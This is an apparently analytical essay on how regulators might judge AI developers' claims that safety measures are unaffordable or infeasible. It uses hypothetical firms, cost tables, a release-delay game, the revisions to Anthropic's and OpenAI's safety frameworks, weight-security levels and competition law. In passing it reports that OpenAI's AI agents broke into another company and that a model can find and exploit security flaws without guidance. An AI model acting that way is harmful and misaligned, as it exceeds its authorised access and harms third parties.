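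The regulator should then look at the money Small has raised from investors, including any raised for a training run. If the investors objected to spending it on safety, that would show only that they preferred the training run.

Spending on capability needs the same scrutiny, though the result may favour the developer. To pay for the package out of revenue, Small would have to cut its compute spending from 80 million dollars to less than 39 million, even if it employed nobody. It would probably lose customers, and a regulator could not call that a simple change of priorities. But if the fixed part cost 5 million dollars instead of 60 million, Small could pay for the whole package by cutting compute by about 9 per cent, and still have the same 20 million for everything else. Refusing to make that cut would look much more like unwillingness.

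Small should also have to show that it looked for substitutes. It might share outside testers with another firm, monitor only the functions that criminals could use, or switch off those functions at night. Redwood Research's post warns that a developer acting under outside pressure will tend to choose measures that satisfy whoever is applying the pressure, and that these may do little for safety. If Small offers a cheaper alternative, the regulator should ask for trials that measure how much risk it removes, and not accept it because it comes with an impressive report.

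Finally, the firm may be able to build something less dangerous. Redwood Research describes the expensive end of safety spending as refraining from training or deploying a model whose risks the developer cannot mitigate. Small has cheaper options, such as selling a coding assistant that cannot scan other people's networks, or a smaller model trained on its customers' own documents. If most of its revenue comes from work that needs no dangerous skills, it could give up those skills at little cost, and its claim that it cannot afford the measure would fail regardless of its finances.

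### Ways to respond

If the plea survives those checks, the regulator still has a choice of remedies:

| Response | What it costs Small | Effect on risk | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, and let Small leave the activity | Its revenue from that activity | Ends Small's share, unless customers move to a less careful supplier | Removes a rival |
| Allow more time | Nothing until the deadline, then $62.4 million a year | Leaves $50 million a year of preventable expected harm | Keeps a rival, with lower costs than firms that comply |
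| Scale duties to capability | $62.4 million a year for a dangerous model, less for a weaker one | Puts precautions where the danger is | Keeps entry easy for weak models and hard for strong ones |
| Supply a shared service | $7.4 million a year | As good as the full package if the service works as well | Lowers the barrier, unless a rival controls the service |
| Subsidise the package | Whatever the subsidy does not cover | As good as if Small had paid | Keeps a rival at taxpayers' expense |
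| Pool liability | A share of damages from other firms' disasters | Depends on how well firms supervise each other | Gives larger firms a reason to help Small or to push it out |

Refusing is easiest to defend when other firms can serve the same customers safely. If Small closed and its customers moved to Middle, which had bought the package, they would still have a supplier and the public would be better protected. The regulator would gain little from closing Small if those customers downloaded an unmonitored model from abroad instead.

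More time makes sense if Small will grow or prices will fall before the extension ends. A three-year extension would leave 150 million dollars of expected harm that the package could have prevented, so the regulator should have a reason to expect one of these changes. An extension without a fixed end date would amount to an exemption. The regulator could also require cheaper precautions during the extension.

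Unlike the revenue thresholds in American state laws, scaling duties to capability would give a poor firm with a powerful model more duties than a rich firm with a weak one. Small could reduce its duties by selling a less capable model. But that option wouldn't help a small firm whose business depends on a model near the frontier, so a regulator that scaled duties to capability would probably need another remedy as well.

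A shared service that charged 5 million dollars a year would cut the fixed cost, which is the source of Small's difficulty, and reduce the package to 7.4 per cent of Small's revenue. The package would then easily pass the Hand formula, since Small would be paying 7.4 million dollars to prevent 50 million of harm. If the service cost 60 million dollars a year to run, regardless of how many firms used it, the supplier would need 12 customers at that price to break even.

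Companies may be slow to offer such a service because, as Friedman points out, once a developer releases a safety tool, others can often copy it, so a tool that would benefit everyone is hard to profit from. A government or an industry body might have to pay for the first version. The regulator would still need to require Small to buy the service, because $7.4 million is far more than the $50,000 Small would save in expected damages. The regulator would also need to test the service for common faults, since a criminal who found a way past it could use the same method on every customer.

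A subsidy that left Small with the same 7.4 million dollars to pay would cost taxpayers 55 million a year, which is more than the 50 million of harm that the package prevents. They would do better to put the money into a shared service. The loans that Congress offered in 1972 suited factories that had to install equipment once, but Small would need a new loan every year and would soon owe more than it could repay.

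Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which other frontier developers must cover the damages that the responsible firm cannot pay. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators might estimate from its compute, its models' parameter counts and its AI revenue. The idea comes from the guaranty associations through which American insurers cover one another's insolvencies. Firms would then have a financial reason to watch their rivals, share safety tools and insure one another if they met certain standards.

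Suppose Small caused the 100-billion-dollar loss and paid its 100 million, and the regulator divided the rest between Large and Middle according to compute spending. Large would owe about 95.1 billion dollars and Middle about 4.8 billion. Neither could pay in full, but if each paid one year's revenue, victims would recover 52 cents per dollar instead of a tenth of a cent. All three developers would be bankrupt, so a regulator would probably have to cap what each firm could owe, and victims would then recover less.

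Sharing losses can make firms careless. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible firm spend all its own money before the others pay. That preserves the firm's existing incentive to be careful, but Small had very little, because it would lose everything in any large disaster with or without the pool. Small would become more careful only if Large and Middle made it. Friedman would consider making the others pay sooner in some cases, such as to save a firm close to a safety breakthrough, and perhaps treating their payments as loans. He also accepts that the scheme needs courts that regularly hold developers liable.

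Pooling would give Large equally strong reasons to lend Small its monitoring tools and to get rid of Small. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption for firms' safety agreements. If legislators granted one, they should limit it to sharing tools and setting safety conditions, and let an excluded firm appeal to someone other than its competitors.

### Do safety rules protect the large laboratories?

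In 2026 critics argued that leading American developers were using safety to protect themselves from cheaper rivals. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' fears were "very genuinely held", but that the companies had no strong protection against competitors and were looking for investors. He did not want governments to let them form a "safety cartel".

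Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, questioned the timing of calls to slow frontier development, which came as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American prices. She thought the companies had both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". By July, OpenAI and Anthropic, usually fierce rivals, had both been warning American officials about powerful Chinese open-weight models.

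The main reply is that a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Tom's Hardware notes that American laboratories have commercial reasons to criticise open-weight rivals but that their concerns may still be valid. Flick's point about abliterated models supports this, since a change that adds no capability can still make a model answer requests that its developer meant to block. Von Thun, who does not oppose regulation, pointed to the EU's duties for models with systemic risk as a better approach because people outside the industry helped decide what is acceptable.

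The critics have a case even if every executive is sincere. In the invented example, the rule costs Large 1.9 per cent of its revenue and Small 62.4 per cent, so it protects Large. The objection is much weaker against a law that places its main duties on developers with revenue above 500 million dollars, because those duties would not apply to Small. It is strongest against rules that apply to every capable model and against limits on publishing weights, which restrict only open developers.

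Legislators can test both sides' claims by asking whether they would accept a shared service. A large developer that supports an expensive rule should be willing to let smaller firms use its safety tools at a fair price. If it resists, legislators have reason to suspect that it values the rule as a barrier to competitors. A small developer that still objects when the package costs 7.4 per cent of its revenue will find it harder to argue that the rule exists to keep it out.

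## Measures that no developer can take alone

A developer with plenty of money may still call a safety measure infeasible if its rivals have not taken it, because by acting alone it would lose customers while the danger continued elsewhere. It may also call a measure infeasible because it needs something money can't buy, such as a government's help against foreign spies. A regulator can check a claim about lost customers against sales figures, but it needs security engineers to judge whether a developer could keep spies out by itself.

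### Two developers and a six-week delay

Suppose Middle and a rival of the same size each have a similar new model ready for release. Either could hold its model back for six weeks to fix dangerous faults. If both wait, most customers wait too, and each firm loses only 10 million dollars in profit. If Middle waits alone, it loses the full 30 million the model would have earned in that time, and the rival makes an extra 20 million from Middle's customers.

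Releasing at once has a cost as well. A disaster with either model would damage trust in both firms, so suppose that each hurried release costs each of them 15 million dollars in expected losses. The totals, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Middle waits | Middle loses 10, rival loses 10 | Middle loses 45, rival gains 5 |
| Middle releases at once | Middle gains 5, rival loses 45 | Middle loses 30, rival loses 30 |

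Whatever the rival does, Middle is 15 million dollars better off releasing at once, and the same is true for the rival. This creates what economists call a collective action problem, in which both release and lose 30 million each, although they would have lost only 10 million each if both had waited.

Middle could afford to wait alone. Waiting would cost it 45 million dollars, which is 2.25 per cent of its revenue and less than half of what it would pay for the package of monitoring, outside tests and audits. The delay is therefore feasible under a firm-specific standard, and Middle is simply unwilling. A better argument for excusing Middle is that its delay would do less good than it seems, because the public would still be exposed to the rival's faulty model.

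A penalty of more than 15 million dollars for releasing immediately would change the result by making waiting the better choice for each firm. Middle could also promise to wait only if the rival does. The rival would then lose 10 million by waiting or 30 million by releasing, so it would wait, as long as each firm could check what the other was doing. If Middle promised to wait regardless, the rival could release immediately and gain 5 million.

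The conditional promise fails if the rival doesn't expect a disaster to hurt it. The rival would then lose 10 million dollars if it and Middle both waited, but nothing if both released at once. Making it wait would take a penalty of more than 30 million dollars.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The first version, from September 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of capability would need. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

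The promise always allowed exceptions, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post giving their own views on the blog of the research institute GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

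In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It also separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps that separation in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. These are three of its four capability thresholds:

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
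|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones, including filters and controls on access | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security against most state attackers |
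| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Experiment with new kinds of security, and log and analyse all critical development work | The same argument for teams that leading states support, and for the developer's own staff |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation on known weapons. Its plan falls furthest short of its recommendation on AI that automates research, the greatest danger, because it says that it can't guarantee safety there by itself.

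Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible firms would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, with an effort to spare smaller ones "unnecessary compliance burden". This would not help Small much, since a necessary burden could still ruin it.

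### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the policy contains three competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises to take a measure only if rivals do so or only while the firm is ahead:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
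- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay as needed here too.
- If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost", it will make a significant effort to match it. It will not necessarily delay anything.

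Both promises to delay apply only to very highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This does not establish that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the policy compares progress with rates from when AI contributed little, not with the previous year's rate.

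A leader's promise to delay also holds only as long as its lead. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay under this commitment would probably last a few months at most. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about models that its competitors may be keeping secret. The promise to match careful competitors requires evidence about all of them, so one careless or secretive firm is enough to release Anthropic from it.

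The commitment to match a better safeguard comes closest to a firm-specific standard, because it compares what the safeguard would cost Anthropic with what it cost the competitor. Anthropic doesn't define "comparable", and the choice of measure can change whether a firm has to act. Suppose Middle has bought the package for 105 million dollars a year. Large would have to pay 960 million, about nine times as much, so it could refuse if the comparison were in dollars. As a share of revenue, Large would pay 1.9 per cent and Middle 5.3 per cent, so Large would have to make the effort. Small's cost of 62.4 million is lower than Middle's in dollars but nearly twelve times as high as a share of revenue.

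A regulator using this test should compare shares of revenue, because comparing dollar amounts would exempt the richest firm and bind the poorest. The test also gives no developer a reason to adopt a safeguard first, and until one does, the others have nothing to match.

### The argument over the dropped promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended the change partly on the grounds that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. Staff had a reason to avoid concluding that a model had crossed a threshold if that conclusion would trigger a pause or a very expensive safeguard. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the models against states by then without something like a pause, which might last years.

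Karnofsky did not rule out a pause by Anthropic alone, but he doubted that it would persuade others in the current political climate. He thought some companies close behind Anthropic would see it as an opportunity. Like the rival that does not expect a disaster to hurt it, these companies would not be swayed by a conditional promise either. Karnofsky regards the commitments that depend on what competitors do mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions.

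Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't fulfil. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on its risks. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They add that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to push harder for regulation.

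Critics object that a promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and that Anthropic dropped its promise as that time approached. There was a precedent in Anthropic's 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards before fully defining the fourth. Anthropic called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. It also said it had defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level, though the original promise had also included warning-sign tests.

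The critics are right that a promise is weak evidence of what a company will do if the company can rewrite it. The old escape clause would probably have weakened the promise anyway, so the public may have lost less than the critics suggest. Anthropic could have stopped training, but it decided in advance that stopping might do more harm than good. That is a judgement about benefit, which outsiders are entitled to check, so the change to the promise is not evidence that a pause was infeasible.

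### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI has a similar clause that works in the opposite direction. When it published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time.

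Anthropic starts from a modest plan and will do more if its competitors do, whereas OpenAI starts from its full requirements and may relax them if a competitor does less. The difference matters most when nobody knows what the competitors are doing, because OpenAI's safeguards then stay in place while Anthropic's extra ones don't take effect.

The weakness of OpenAI's clause is the phrase "meaningfully increase". If five developers each relaxed a safeguard and added 2 per cent to the overall risk, each could call its own addition small, but the total would rise by 10 per cent. Anthropic faces the same temptation, and partly deals with it by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems are dangerous anyway.

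In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may not appear in the new version.

### Security against foreign governments

Protecting a model's weights from a determined state is the clearest example of a measure that may be beyond any developer's means. In 2024 the American research institute RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

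| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

RAND concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. No developer could have reached it, however rich, so it was not technologically feasible for the industry. The feasibility of level 4 is less clear. Anthropic recommends roughly that level for the industry, so it presumably thinks developers could reach it if they all accepted the expense and delay.

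Defences have improved since then. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar ones. Within its own systems, Anthropic has discovered and repaired over 18,000 security flaws. It is also replacing other companies' software with its own, using its model Claude to speed up the work.

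These steps do not show that Anthropic has reached level 4. The number of flaws suggests how much work remained, and attackers can use AI to look for flaws too. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A regulator that set a deadline for level 4 or 5 would have to allow for both attackers and defenders getting better.

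Even perfect security at one developer does limited good if thieves can steal a similar model elsewhere. Suppose thieves have a 20 per cent chance each year of stealing Large's model and, independently, the same chance of stealing a rival's equally dangerous one. They then have a 36 per cent chance of getting at least one. If only Large cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, that chance falls to about 22 per cent. If the rival does the same, it falls to about 4 per cent.

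Large's spending therefore removes about 14 percentage points of risk if its rival is careless and 18 if its rival is careful. A proportionality test could require the spending only when the rival is careful, even though it would cost Large the same in both cases. The difference would be larger if thieves switched to whichever firm was easier to rob.

Cooperation could also reduce how much security developers need. Anthropic argues that developers under a credible safety regime would not have to protect their model weights from one another, only from the strongest attackers outside the regime. If the regime included the leading states, a measure that is infeasible today might become unnecessary.

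### What OpenAI and Anthropic did by themselves in 2026

The two companies slowed some of their work in 2026, though no rule required it. On August 7 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls, and the work was still on hold on August 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

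On September 28 OpenAI halted the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI has said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. The summary gives no estimate of the disadvantage. In the post, OpenAI proposed limits that all developers would observe until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate.

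Anthropic announced its six-week delay on November 30, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another during testing, while smaller research projects continued.

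These decisions show that a leading developer can bear a delay of several weeks, which weakens any similar firm's claim that such a delay would ruin it. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

These cases show much less about longer delays. If Anthropic led an American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. Against a Chinese rival six to 12 months behind, it would use up between 12 and 23 per cent. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had also raised 81 billion dollars by selling shares, and it still had other models to sell. Small has no such reserves. OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into another company, when carrying on as before might have been more expensive than stopping.

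Neither company was acting entirely alone. After Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind said within hours that they agreed, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. A firm gives up less by slowing down first if it expects its rivals to follow.

A developer can even profit from going first. In the two-firm example, if a reputation for caution were worth more than 15 million dollars to Middle, it would do better to wait even if its rival released at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this happens. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap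 that investors in Anthropic's share sale would also be paying partly for its safety credibility.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less convinced, because Anthropic also races to build the most capable models and so encourages others to race. He also objects to Amodei's statement that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's concern about authoritarian states getting there first applies to a pause that leaves them out. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei answered no, feasibility would not be his main objection.

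Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one. For the industry, Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more a company may accept when its rivals have to do the same.

### What competition law allows

Developers that agree with each other to slow down may break competition law. The American Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it did any good. If Middle and its rival privately agreed to hold back their models for six weeks, a court could treat that as an agreement to limit output.

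A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust liability for such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers could argue that they were only setting a safety standard, but the closer their agreement came to fixing release dates, the weaker that argument would be.

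European law leaves more room for agreements between competitors. It allows an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves enough of it in place. In 1999 the European Commission let makers of washing machines agree to stop selling their least efficient models. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among AI developers to test for two days and no longer would be closer to the diesel case, even if they called it a safety standard.

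Developers run less antitrust risk if they share safety tools, publish their test results or develop common tests that any firm may use, because none of this stops a firm from competing. Exchanging release dates or training plans is riskier. Commitments conditional on competitors' actions fall in between. A company that publishes its own policy and watches what others do has not made an agreement with them. However, a public promise to delay if named rivals delay could look like an invitation to make one.

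U.S. law generally allows developers to lobby legislators together for a rule that binds them all, even if the rule would reduce competition. If a law required Middle and its rival to wait six weeks, they would not need an agreement with each other, and neither could gain by releasing first.
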